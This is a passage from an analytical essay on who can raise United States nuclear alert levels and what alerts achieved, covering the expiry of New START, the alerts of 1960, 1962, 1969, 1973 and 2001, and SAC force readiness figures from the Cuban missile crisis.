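Militaries also increasingly use the same sensors for conventional and nuclear warning. For much of the nuclear age the two kinds of system were separate, according to *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. A country fighting a conventional war had little reason to attack its enemy's nuclear warning systems, because doing so would not have hampered the enemy's conventional operations and would have been an unmistakable sign of a coming nuclear attack. Now that one network may track missiles, guide conventional strikes and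 provide nuclear warning, an enemy could have good conventional reasons to disable it. In the terms of the Bayes example, attacks on warning systems were once very rare without real preparations for nuclear war, but could become fairly common without them. The side that lost its sensors would also have less information for judging what the attack meant.

### The loss of treaty data

Before it expired, New START limited American and Russian forces and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Each side also regularly gave the other data on its forces and notice of certain changes, such as the movement of missiles. This gave each country a baseline for the other's forces that did not depend on satellite pictures alone.

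Most of that information was lost well before the treaty expired, so the expiry mainly removed the legal limits. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In November 2022, Lewis and Stein were still discussing how inspectors could return amid COVID restrictions and a war, in the podcast episode *New New START or New Finish?* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the exchange of treaty data and notifications broke down that year.

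Satellites can still count silos, bombers and submarines in port. Inspectors could check how many warheads were inside a missile, but satellites cannot easily show this. A satellite picture also doesn't show why a missile has left its base. A notification might have let analysts recognize a routine transfer for maintenance, but without one they have to work out whether the move is for maintenance, part of an exercise or the start of a dispersal.

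Now that the limits have ended, either country may add warheads to its missiles as a long-term policy, which creates a further ambiguity. Convoys carrying warheads from depots to missile bases would be alarming in a crisis. If they became a normal part of a build-up lasting several years, analysts would learn less from seeing them and might overlook the ones that mattered.

These effects are probably modest so far. Both countries have watched each other's forces for decades, and there is no public evidence that either has misread a movement because the data stopped. But old inspection data become less useful as forces change, and no replacement is close. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that negotiations should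 already have begun, and he expected them to take a long time once they did (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

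## Who can order United States nuclear forces to a higher alert?

Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons, but several other people can raise the readiness of the forces that carry them. Defense secretaries and the Joint Chiefs of Staff have ordered alerts, and Smithsonian magazine reports that some commanders have put their own units on limited alert.

Even on alert, crews need a separate order to fire. When Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 3 in 1973, Minuteman crews in Montana took their launch keys and authentication cards out of a safe and laid them on the console. The keys and cards stayed there, unused, for the rest of the alert.

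Presidents have played very different parts in past alerts.

| Alert | Who decided | The president's part |
|---|---|---|
| May 1960, worldwide | Defense Secretary Thomas Gates | Heard about it beforehand |
| October 1962, SAC to DEFCON 2 | General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on a proposal from the head of the Air Force | Unclear |
| October 1969, no change in DEFCON | President Nixon | Gave the instruction himself |
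| October 1973, worldwide | Henry Kissinger and other senior officials | Absent |
| September 2001, worldwide | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld | Heard about it half an hour later |

Presidential control over nuclear use has also had exceptions. Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances, an arrangement called predelegation. Kennedy's advisers feared that it would lead to an unauthorized launch and urged him to end it, but he neither renewed nor withdrew Eisenhower's letters granting the authority. General Thomas Power, the SAC commander who put the bombers on alert during the Cuban crisis in October 1962, believed that he could also order them to attack if he lost contact with the president.

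### The formal rules

While SAC existed, the "National Command Authority" directed both the DEFCON level and the war orders, according to the National Security Archive. The term meant the president and the secretary of defense. In practice, either could raise the alert alone, as Secretary Gates did, but the secretary could not order a strike while the president was alive and in contact.

The Joint Chiefs turned these decisions into orders for the commands. They controlled SAC more closely than the other commands because of its nuclear mission, at least up to 1953, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) wrote for the Pentagon. The detailed instructions are in a set of emergency action procedures, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) revised that April to fit a new version of the war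 plan. Commanders who receive an alert order may take extra steps for readiness and defense, within limits.

NORAD needed separate rules because it was a joint American and Canadian command. Under an agreement that took effect on October 2, 1959, the two countries' chiefs of staff had to agree before NORAD raised its readiness in a period of international tension, and each had to consult its political leaders. The two governments were also to hold parallel talks. If they decided to let NORAD's commander order the increase, they had to agree on whether to announce it and what to say. Each side promised to warn the other of important exercises where possible, so that both could handle public comment.

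Canada had reason to want a say in U.S. nuclear alerts. State Department memos from 1959, published by the National Security Archive, describe Canadian officials as increasingly worried that Strategic Air Command's nuclear-armed flights over their country might start a war.

Whoever could raise the alert could also bring into force looser rules on handling nuclear weapons. Under another agreement of 1959, American interceptors could carry nuclear air-to-air weapons into Canadian airspace once NORAD's commander had declared "Air Defense Readiness", the equivalent of DEFCON 1. The threshold was lower in Alaska, where the Joint Chiefs agreed in December 1959 to allow nuclear-armed interceptors to fly under conditions of increased readiness. NORAD had argued that Alaska's position, climate and short reaction times made it essential to get these interceptors into the air early.

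### Gates in Paris, May 1960

Gates was in Paris with Eisenhower for the summit with Khrushchev, two weeks after the loss of the U-2. On the night of Sunday, May 15, the Americans knew roughly what Khrushchev would say the next morning, and Gates concluded that Khrushchev meant to wreck the conference. At about midnight Gates asked for "a quiet increase in command readiness", particularly in communications, without public notice if possible. He told Eisenhower and the secretary of state, Christian Herter, before the order went out. Herter raised no objection, and nobody consulted the National Security Council.

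Gates explained the alert on June 2, in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto* (1960). He had no information that Soviet forces were massing, and he did not expect a surprise attack. But he, Eisenhower and Herter were overseas, so he wanted to check the communications they would need in an emergency. He also wanted commanders to be able to raise readiness quickly if things got worse. He said nobody had asked him to order the alert, and he took full responsibility for it.

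Burr and Kimball give the usual chronology, in which the alert came after Khrushchev walked out of the summit, but Gates said he ordered it the night before the leaders met. Gates is the better witness on this point, and his account fits a cable that Burr and Kimball cite, sent by the Joint Chiefs to the American commander in Europe and dated May 15. Gates was therefore acting on a forecast that the talks would fail.

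Gates called the order a "communications alert" and had not meant any forces to move. It nevertheless became the first use of the new DEFCON system, and some commands went further than he had expected. In one or two places, officers thought the Joint Chiefs wanted more aircraft on alert and called in off-duty pilots to ready about two extra planes. Reporters asked Gates about the alert as soon as he got off the plane home, and he said he found it incredible that anyone would question it.

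A defense secretary asked for a discreet check of communications, but the request led to a worldwide alert that made the news. The alert had very little practical effect, and the Joint Chiefs liked the result enough to recommend more frequent alerts without notice.

### Did General Power act alone in October 1962?

One account of the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Media Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis 50th Anniversary Consensus Announcement and DEFCON 2*, says that Power at SAC and the head of Air Defense Command put SAC on DEFCON 2 unilaterally, as standing orders allowed. It adds that Kennedy and his staff were outraged.

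Declassified orders contradict this, at least for SAC. On October 22 Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff and Power's predecessor at SAC, sent Taylor a list of measures to deter Soviet military action. They included DEFCON 3 for American forces worldwide and a "maximum readiness posture" for SAC by noon the next day. Taylor wrote "OK" beside the other measures, but beside the SAC posture he wrote that SAC should reach it when the blockade of Cuba took effect. On October 23 the Joint Chiefs cabled Power to begin generating his forces at 1400 hours the following day. The blockade began at that hour if they meant Greenwich time, as military messages usually do. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* reproduces both documents and describes DEFCON 2 as SAC's translation of the instruction.

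So Power was following orders. His superiors had chosen the measure, delayed it by almost a day, and made clear in their cable that it applied only to SAC.

Burr, in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, says SAC went to DEFCON 2 within hours of Kennedy's televised speech on October 22. That would mean Power moved more than a day ahead of his orders. The cable is better evidence, because the Joint Chiefs are unlikely to have told SAC on October 23 to start something it had already done. Taylor had approved the worldwide move to DEFCON 3 on the day of the speech, and Burr's short summary may treat the two steps as one.

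The evidence on how Power announced the alert is weaker. JFK+50's *We Stood Eyeball to Eyeball* (2015), a post on a blog about Kennedy's presidency, reports that he broadcast an unscrambled alert message over open radio channels. This would have suited LeMay's purpose, since an alert can deter only an adversary who notices it. But Taylor's note and the Joint Chiefs' cable, as the Archive describes them, dealt with when SAC should act and which forces the order covered. Neither seems to have included an instruction to let the Soviets hear the message. If Power chose the channel himself, he decided how visible the alert would be to the Soviets, even though he had no authority to raise it.

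It is also unclear whether Kennedy or McNamara approved this particular step. In the documents, it passes from LeMay to Taylor to Power, all generals. Civilian leaders watched the blockade much more closely. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, wanted the navy to use "minimum force", and the standard naval rules worried Kennedy's advisers because they let local commanders decide when to use force against a ship that resisted a search. The White House intervened to make sure nobody boarded a Soviet ship without first consulting civilian leaders.

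### September 11, 2001

According to the notes to the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime* chapter, Rumsfeld's order to go to DEFCON 3 went out over a military conference call at 10:43 a.m., about an hour after an airliner hit the Pentagon. At 10:44 Rumsfeld spoke to Vice President Dick Cheney, who asked him to run the matter by the president. At 10:45 the officers on the call were told to "hold off", but a minute later the order was back in force.

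Rumsfeld thought the matter was urgent. He had consulted the Pentagon's directives, concluded that he could issue the order himself, and decided to brief the president afterward. He briefed President Bush at 11:15, while Air Force One was flying to Louisiana. The vice president is not in the military chain of command, which runs from the president to the defense secretary, so Cheney could only ask for a delay.

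The call followed a format for nuclear war, which was a poor fit for a hijacking, according to *9/11* (2014), a former commission staff member's analysis of the partly declassified transcript. The duty officer opened by announcing that an air attack on North America might be in progress. Officers first set up the call at a classification too high for the Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the air traffic system, and the agency did not get through until after 10:15.

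Russia had scheduled an exercise with air-launched cruise missiles. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had the American defense attaché in Moscow ask the Russians to cancel it, and they did. The United States was lucky that relations were good enough for the request to work. If relations had been worse, Russian officers might have seen an American nuclear alert during their own exercise and had to guess what it was for.

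The episode is probably the best public guide to how the Pentagon interprets its own rules, since Rumsfeld checked them before he acted. Even if Congress limited the president's power to order a nuclear strike, or required a human decision before one, the defense secretary could still raise the alert under those rules unless the law also covered readiness.

### How much should presidents delegate?

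One argument for delegation is that an attack could kill the country's leaders or cut them off. Wainstein and colleagues describe growing doubt by 1953 that the national command would survive a surprise attack, and in 1960 SAC still considered its own communications highly vulnerable. If only the president could raise the alert, an enemy could keep most of the bombers on the ground by killing the president or cutting him off. When a senator asked Gates whether he had been thinking of Pearl Harbor in Paris, Gates said he certainly had. Another argument for delegation is that leaders can cancel a mistaken alert.

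That argument is strongest when there are only minutes to act, but most alerts allow more time. Gates had time to speak to Eisenhower and Herter. Taylor chose to wait a day. Even on September 11, Rumsfeld reached Cheney within a minute and Bush within about half an hour, while force generation takes hours or days. Commanders do need authority to protect their own forces at once, for instance by launching bombers. It is harder to see why anyone should raise the general alert level without first trying to reach the president.

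Advocates of tighter civilian control worry about signals that leaders did not intend. Soviet officers who heard Power's message could not have known whether Kennedy or Power had chosen the channel. They would probably have assumed Kennedy had, because governments tend to read an adversary's moves as deliberate. Alerts can also cause trouble at home and among allies. Smithsonian magazine notes that calling alerts too often, or for the wrong reasons, can bring a political backlash and exhaust the troops.

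Requiring the president to approve every alert would not have solved the problem in 1960. Eisenhower knew about that alert in advance, but it still went further than Gates wanted because the Joint Chiefs and then the commands had to interpret a general instruction. In 1962, presidential approval would not have determined which radio channel Power used. Civilian leaders who care about the signal an alert sends have to specify the alert level, what the forces should do, and what an adversary should see.

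## What did the alert of October 1962 do?

The Cuban missile crisis produced the highest American alert of the Cold War. In a little over two weeks, SAC roughly doubled the number of nuclear weapons it had ready to use. Historians still argue over whether the alert helped Kennedy get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba or mainly made the crisis more dangerous.

### The sequence of decisions

An American U-2 photographed the missile sites on October 14, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. By October 21 he was considering a naval blockade. In a telegram that day, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) told the main commands that forces worldwide would go to DEFCON 3 when Kennedy announced the blockade, probably the next evening. They wanted the strongest possible deterrent to Soviet military action, but they told commanders to avoid steps in other regions that might look provocative or alarm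 civilians. They admitted that nobody could predict the Soviet reaction accurately.

LeMay wanted to go further. His memorandum of October 22, the U.S. Air Force's *Additional Decisions* (1962), proposed putting an eighth of the bombers on airborne alert and dispersing others, as well as maximum readiness for SAC. He argued that American readiness had been a clear warning to the Soviet Union and China in the Lebanon and Taiwan crises, and that ready forces would give the president more flexibility if the Soviets hit back. Burr and Kimball point out that SAC went on alert over Lebanon in 1958, but that over Taiwan that year the United States relied on nuclear-armed aircraft carriers instead.

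Taylor approved the list, with a delay for SAC. The times below are Washington times and come mainly from Norris, who used SAC's own history of the crisis.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 22, 5 p.m. | SAC begins the larger airborne alert; B-47 bombers start to disperse |
| October 22, 7 p.m. | Forces worldwide go to DEFCON 3 as Kennedy begins his televised speech |
| October 24, 10 a.m. | SAC goes to DEFCON 2 as the blockade takes effect |
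| October 28 | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles |
| November 4 | SAC has its largest number of weapons ready |
| November 21 | SAC leaves DEFCON 2 and ends the larger airborne alert |
| November 24 | The B-47s return to their bases; American forces in Europe return to normal |
| November 27 | SAC returns to DEFCON 4, its usual level |

Accounts disagree about when DEFCON 2 began and ended. A start at 10 a.m. on October 24 matches the Joint Chiefs' cable to General Power, and Burr (2020) gives the same date in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*. He adds that White House staff knew about DEFCON 2 in advance, which makes it harder to believe the story that the alert outraged them.

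In his summary of the SAC history, Burr writes that SAC stayed on high alert until November 24. SAC came down from DEFCON 2 on November 21, and its B-47s returned to their home bases on November 24, so the two dates probably refer to different parts of the same stand-down.

SAC spent 28 days at DEFCON 2, 24 of them after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles. American officials weren't sure he would keep his word. Secretary of State Dean Rusk worried about "a gigantic hoax", and the two governments were still arguing over Soviet Il-28 bombers in Cuba. Kennedy lifted the blockade on November 20, and SAC left DEFCON 2 the next day.

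### How quickly did SAC get ready?

| Date | Bombers ready | Long-range missiles ready | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19 | 653 | 112 | 1,422 |
| October 24 | 1,436 | 145 | about 2,900 |
| November 4 | 1,479 | 182 | 2,962 |

Nearly all of the increase had come by October 24, the day SAC went to DEFCON 2, and the next 11 days added only about 60 weapons. Such a fast increase is surprising if bases began generating the whole force only that morning. Some bases may have started earlier, or the figures may count aircraft that still needed a few hours' work. Norris reports that 92.5 percent of SAC's bombers and missiles could launch within an hour while it was at DEFCON 2.

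The figures conflict slightly. Norris gives the November 4 total as 2,962 weapons in one place and 2,952 in another. He reports that the missiles peaked at 182 on November 3, while Ritter (2012), in *SAC during the 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, gives 186. Norris's missile figure is probably better because he breaks it down into 121 Atlas, 53 Titan and 8 Minuteman missiles.

Before the crisis, 12 armed B-52s took off each day on airborne alert. SAC raised this to 66 a day and then, by November 5, to 75. Each flight lasted about 24 hours, so some 65 armed bombers were in the air at any moment. Norris estimates that each carried at least 4.4 megatons, which would make a total of more than 280 megatons. Over a month, SAC launched 2,088 B-52 flights.

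The B-47s had a shorter range and did not join the airborne alert. Instead, SAC sent 183 of them from 15 bases to 32 military and civilian airfields. The first left within two hours of the order, and all had moved within a day. Air Force film on the website History in Pieces shows some of them lined up under guard at Memphis Airport on October 26.

The navy also raised the number of Polaris missile submarines on alert from the usual three to seven. Two of the extra submarines had been under repair at Holy Loch, their base in Scotland, with pumps, motors and electronics in pieces. Both were at sea within 24 hours. A Soviet trawler regularly watched the port, so Moscow probably learned that the submarines had left.

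### Why was Europe different?

When the crisis began, General Lauris Norstad commanded both American and NATO forces in Europe. On October 22 he told his subordinates to collect more intelligence, guard against sabotage and check their supplies, but to do nothing that the Soviets might consider provocative. His orders were consistent with the Joint Chiefs' telegram. His forces were close to the Soviet bloc, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union would respond to the blockade by moving against West Berlin.

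U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Chronology of USAFE Response to the Cuban Crisis* (1962) describes day by day how this affected the aircraft. The air commander, General Truman Landon, first heard about Cuba officially at a meeting in Paris eight hours before Kennedy's speech. He had already complained about having to ship more than a million pounds of ammunition to the United States, which left his forces less ready for war.

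On October 23, with Norstad's agreement, Landon ordered a discreet and gradual increase in readiness. He brought 92 aircraft back from a training center to their bases in Britain, doubled the number of interceptors on short alert, and stopped most training so that mechanics could get more aircraft working. But on November 1 Norstad blocked a plan to move a single squadron of fighter-bombers from France to a German base. SAC, by contrast, had dispersed 183 bombers in a day. It is unclear whether Norstad's command ever formally declared DEFCON 3, but it did much less than SAC.

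Even this quieter alert loosened control over some nuclear weapons. According to Norris, in April Kennedy had banned loading certain bombs onto F-100 fighter-bombers because the bombs had no electronic locks. On October 27 his generals persuaded him to lift the ban.

The alert also weakened the forces it was meant to prepare. By November 14 Landon was reporting that his pilots were losing proficiency and that idle aircraft were breaking down unusually often. His superiors at US European Command asked him to maintain readiness indefinitely or suggest another way to achieve it. Landon replied that he could not keep it up forever, and two days later they let him send aircraft back to training.

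### How did the Soviet Union respond?

On October 23 the Soviet government announced that it was cancelling all leave, keeping troops in its missile, air defense and submarine forces past their discharge dates, and ordering all its forces to raise their readiness and vigilance. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the Warsaw Pact commander, told the pact's members to take similar steps. Two days later the army newspaper, Red Star, printed parts of a speech in which the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, emphasized the power of Soviet missiles and their ability to strike at the first signal.

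Much less is known about what Soviet forces did. Burr and Kimball conclude that the Soviet Union raised its nuclear alert level, but not as high as the United States did. Norris, following a historian of the Soviet missile forces, counts 42 missiles that could reach the United States. He could not establish whether they were all ready to fire at assigned targets.

The clearest evidence of a physical step is that, during the crisis, crews fueled two SS-6 missiles at Baikonur, the Soviet space launch center, and attached warheads to them. These missiles were normally reserved for space exploration. An SS-6 took 20 hours to prepare and could stay ready for no more than a day, so they could not have been on continuous alert. The Soviet Union also had about 160 long-range bombers, but it is unknown whether any were loaded with weapons and had crews standing by.

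On November 21, the day SAC left DEFCON 2, Moscow announced seven steps to reduce readiness. The first was to return its strategic missile troops from "full" combat readiness to normal training. Taken literally, the announcement means that the missile force had been at its highest readiness level until then. But the Soviet government had just backed down in public, which gave it a reason to say that its forces had been fully prepared to fight, and little physical evidence exists to check the statement.

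### Did the alert strengthen Kennedy's hand?

Ritter, writing as an official Air Force historian, credits SAC with helping to prevent the crisis from escalating. The Soviet Union made no move against West Berlin or the American missiles in Turkey, which is the outcome LeMay said the alert would help bring about. However, Ritter offers no evidence from the Soviet side on whether Khrushchev would have made such a move without the alert.

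Khrushchev ordered some of his ships to turn back on October 23, after Kennedy's speech and the move to DEFCON 3 but a day before SAC went to DEFCON 2, so DEFCON 2 could not have prompted that order. The alert also did not stop work on the missiles in Cuba. On October 22, none had been fueled, targeted or fitted with a warhead. By October 28, according to the general who commanded them, six to eight launchers were operational.

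Much of the argument is about whether nuclear superiority mattered. If it did, the side with more weapons could take more risks, and showing them off would have helped Kennedy. But Khrushchev already knew he was far behind. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov later said that Khrushchev and his military advisers put the American advantage at about 17 to 1. Norris thinks it was nearer 12 to 1, with some 300 Soviet weapons able to reach the United States. Even on October 19, SAC alone had nearly five weapons ready for each of those 300. The alert raised this to about ten, but it is hard to see why the increase would have frightened Khrushchev if the earlier ratio had not.

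American nuclear superiority also gave Kennedy little protection. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces. The Soviet arsenal had changed by autumn 1962, but even a few surviving missiles could have destroyed American cities.

Burr has a different explanation for how the alert might have helped. He thinks DEFCON 2 made the danger of nuclear war plain and encouraged both leaders to settle before events got out of hand. He also thinks a settlement would have been much harder to reach without concessions such as Kennedy's secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy still had to make that promise, though he gave up little militarily, since the missiles were obsolete and he had already wanted them gone.

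Burr's explanation is plausible, though nobody can separate the effect of the alert from that of the blockade, the preparations to invade Cuba, or the loss of an American U-2 over the island on October 27. It is also a weaker claim than LeMay's, because an alert that frightened both leaders would have pressured Kennedy to compromise too.

### Did it make an unwanted war more likely?

There is little sign that SAC's alert set off a spiral in which each side's precautions confirmed the other's fears. Soviet forces seem to have raised their readiness only partly, and Norris thinks it probably helped that both arsenals were still immature. In later decades the two sides' forces and warning systems were more tightly linked, so one alert could more easily have set off another.

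Several of the most dangerous moments also had little to do with SAC's alert. Soviet air defenses shot down the U-2 during a reconnaissance flight. The National Security Archive's *The Underwater Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022) recounts that on the same day the captain of a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo, and the Americans did not know about it. SAC's alert brought its own risk of accidents, and it meant that far more weapons would have been ready if one of these incidents had led to war.

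An American invasion of Cuba was probably the most likely route to nuclear war. By October 24 there were 158 Soviet nuclear warheads on the island or in its ports, but McNamara and other officials did not believe that the warheads for the Soviet missiles had arrived. Sixty were for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The other 98 were for shorter-range weapons: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 for aircraft bombs.

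American intelligence spotted a Luna rocket launcher in Cuba on October 25, but officials learned only decades later that nuclear warheads for the rockets had been there too. Pentagon planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion even if nobody used nuclear weapons, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012). Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander in Cuba ever had authority to use his short-range weapons without Moscow's approval, but he may have been physically able to do so either way.

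The alert would have mattered a great deal if Soviet troops in Cuba had used a tactical nuclear weapon against an invasion force. The American war plan had a few options for holding back parts of the attack, but in practice they were all massive strikes, and SAC had twice as many weapons ready for them as in mid-October. There is only thin evidence that the alert made war more likely, but much clearer evidence that it would have made a war worse.

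SAC's readiness also depended on American leaders' mistaken beliefs about Cuba. SAC returned to its normal alert level on November 27, while the Soviet short-range nuclear weapons were still in Cuba. Soviet troops loaded them onto a ship on November 30, and it sailed for home the next day.

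## Do alerts work as signals? The United States in 1969 and 1973

In 1962 American leaders wanted the alert to prepare their forces for war as well as to impress the Soviet Union. President Nixon's administration later raised nuclear readiness twice, mainly to send Moscow a message. Nixon ordered the first alert himself, in secret, in October 1969. His advisers ordered the second overnight in October 1973, hoping to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt.

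An alert can influence an adversary only if the adversary notices it, understands what it is about, and believes that the government that ordered it might act. The 1969 alert probably met none of these conditions. The 1973 alert was obvious, but Soviet leaders misread it.

### What Nixon ordered in 1969

As Eisenhower's vice president, Nixon came to believe that nuclear threats against China had ended the Korean War in 1953. Eisenhower believed it too, and told President Johnson in 1965 that he had sent a nuclear warning through the Indian prime minister. State Department officials then searched the files and found only vague messages that someone could conceivably have read as a nuclear warning, according to the National Security Archive (2023). Nixon developed the idea into his "madman theory", which held that adversaries would give way if they thought him capable of extreme force. Henry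 Kissinger, his national security adviser, later described the method as pushing "so many chips into the pot" that the other side might think the Americans were crazy.

The balance of forces had changed since the 1950s. By the time Nixon became president, the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States, which surprised him, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents from those years.

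Nixon and Kissinger tried smaller feints in 1969 before they turned to nuclear forces. In the spring the navy practiced laying mines in Subic Bay in the Philippines, so that North Vietnam would fear a blockade of its main port, Haiphong. Nixon then sent Hanoi a private warning that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" if there was no settlement by November 1. His staff prepared a campaign of mining and bombing called Duck Hook, and a September report on possible operations included two options for using nuclear weapons against supply routes. Nixon called off the campaign in October, partly because opponents of the war had planned large demonstrations for October 15 and November 15, and ordered the alert instead.

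Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, told Nixon in an October 11 memorandum that the actions would be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening." He said the first steps would need no consultation with allies and no extra money, and would not weaken any essential mission. These steps began on October 13. Commands stopped training flights, kept radio silence and put more bombers on ground alert. On October 17 the White House approved a second phase, to last until October 30. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had planned it to send the Soviets increasingly intense signals.

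The second phase included the most dramatic steps. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reproduces an October 23 order for SAC bases to load nuclear weapons onto selected bombers and leave them ready to fly, without crews on board. Three days later, nuclear-armed bombers began to circle over Alaska. According to Burr and Kimball's later article, they flew over the north of the state for 18 hours at a time.

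These flights, code-named Giant Lance, came from a set of alert options that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had developed in the late 1960s for political crises. Giant Lance was also part of war planning. By fiscal year 1974 it had nine orbits, and the great majority of its targets were cities and industrial areas, according to SAC.

The Joint Chiefs told the Pacific command to keep as many missile submarines on patrol as it could. Warships carried out unusual maneuvers from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan, and the navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to Haiphong. Planners considered extra reconnaissance flights around the edges of the Soviet Union but rejected them because of the risk of an incident.

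### Who knew what it was for?

Hardly anyone who carried out the alert knew its purpose. Wheeler's first cable to the commanders, on October 10, said that a "higher authority" wanted to test their readiness for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union. Nobody expected a confrontation, and later messages dropped the word "confrontation." If the alert leaked, press officers could say only that "we do not comment on readiness tests." The public first learned of the alert in 1983, from a book by the journalist Seymour Hersh.

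Wheeler himself did not know the alert's purpose. On November 6, a week after it ended, he wrote to Laird that its success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown." He suggested that next time "at least you and I and the senior commanders" should be told, which implies that he thought Laird had not been told either.

This secrecy affected what the forces did. Sagan and Suri (2003) argue in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that commanders resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others with extra vigor when it suited their organizations. Many details of the alert therefore reflected the commanders' interests as much as Nixon's aims. Wheeler had also asked the commanders for ideas, although they did not know what message the alert was meant to send Moscow. Admiral John McCain, who commanded forces in the Pacific, suggested closer surveillance of Soviet ships going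 to North Vietnam, and General Bruce Holloway of SAC proposed ways to make the bomber alert more visible.

### Was it about Vietnam or China?

Burr and Kimball think Nixon wanted to alarm Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam for concessions at the Paris peace talks. Sagan and Suri also see the alert as a signal about Vietnam. The most direct evidence is the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. On October 17 he wrote that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and North Vietnamese.

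The timing also points to Vietnam. Kissinger had asked the Pentagon for a plan to show Moscow that the United States was preparing for "any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969", the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces a list of questions about the alert that Laird's staff gave him for a meeting with the Joint Chiefs scheduled for October 20. The questions were about whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese had noticed the alert, and with what effect, and none mentioned China.

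The rival explanation is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China. The border dispute between the two countries was worsening, and American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the border over three years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000). Kissinger left the alert out of his memoirs, but he wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China.

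State Department historians with full access to the classified record set out both explanations in a 2011 volume on the period. They concluded that the documents offered "no definitive explanation", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. Their conclusion is fair, since nobody has found a paper in which Nixon states his purpose. But several documents written at the time support the Vietnam explanation, while the case for China rests on the general situation and one oblique sentence in a memoir. Vietnam is the more likely motive, though Nixon may have had both in mind.

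### Did Moscow notice in 1969?

Soviet forces noticed at least part of the alert. On October 22, Wheeler reported that the Soviet navy had observed American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden. The Joint Chiefs recommended continuing that exercise, presumably so that the Soviets would keep seeing it.

There is no sign that the alert worried Soviet leaders. On October 27 the CIA reported that it had seen no "acute concern" in Moscow and no trace of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news or diplomacy. The report came too early to cover the whole operation, because the armed flights over Alaska had begun only the day before. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, showed no knowledge of the alert when he met an American official a few days after it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*.

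For a short time Kissinger thought the plan might be working. Dobrynin had asked to see Nixon, and Kissinger told Haldeman that this could be a "big break" on Vietnam. But editors' notes to Wheeler's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969) quote two telephone calls on October 20 in which he gave low odds of success. At 11:10 a.m. he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that the chance was 30 percent. By 12:30 p.m. he was telling his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that it was 10 percent, and that "it has no business succeeding, but it may." He did not name the alert in either call, but the editors believe he was referring to it.

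The Soviet Union did not help with the peace talks. Burr and Kimball think Soviet leaders may have found the alert pointless or not credible, because the United States and the Soviet Union were not in a crisis at the time. They also think Nixon and Kissinger greatly overestimated Moscow's influence over Hanoi. If so, the alert could have failed even if Soviet leaders had noticed, understood and believed it.

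Sagan and Suri call the result "the worst of all worlds", because the alert was dangerous as well as ineffective.

### The night of October 24, 1973

The 1973 alert grew out of a failed ceasefire. The United States and the Soviet Union had arranged for the fighting between Israel and its neighbors to stop on October 22. Israel kept fighting and surrounded Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 soldiers, on the east bank of the Suez Canal.

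Kissinger, who was now secretary of state as well as national security adviser, was partly responsible for the ceasefire violations. On his way home from negotiating the ceasefire in Moscow, he stopped in Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight. He expected the violations to last a few hours. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suspected that Kissinger had betrayed him, according to the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Christenson, Crain and Hunt, 2024), a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. The times below come from the same chapter.

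| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| October 24, 7:05 p.m. | Dobrynin tells Kissinger that Moscow will support sending Soviet and American troops to enforce the ceasefire |
| 9:35 p.m. | Dobrynin reads Kissinger a letter from Brezhnev to Nixon |
| About 10:40 p.m. | Seven officials meet in the White House Situation Room without Nixon |
| 11:41 p.m. | Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, orders DEFCON 3 worldwide |
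| After midnight | The group orders more aircraft carriers toward the fighting, recalls 75 B-52s from Guam and alerts the 82nd Airborne Division |
| October 25, 5:40 a.m. | A reply to Brezhnev goes out in Nixon's name |

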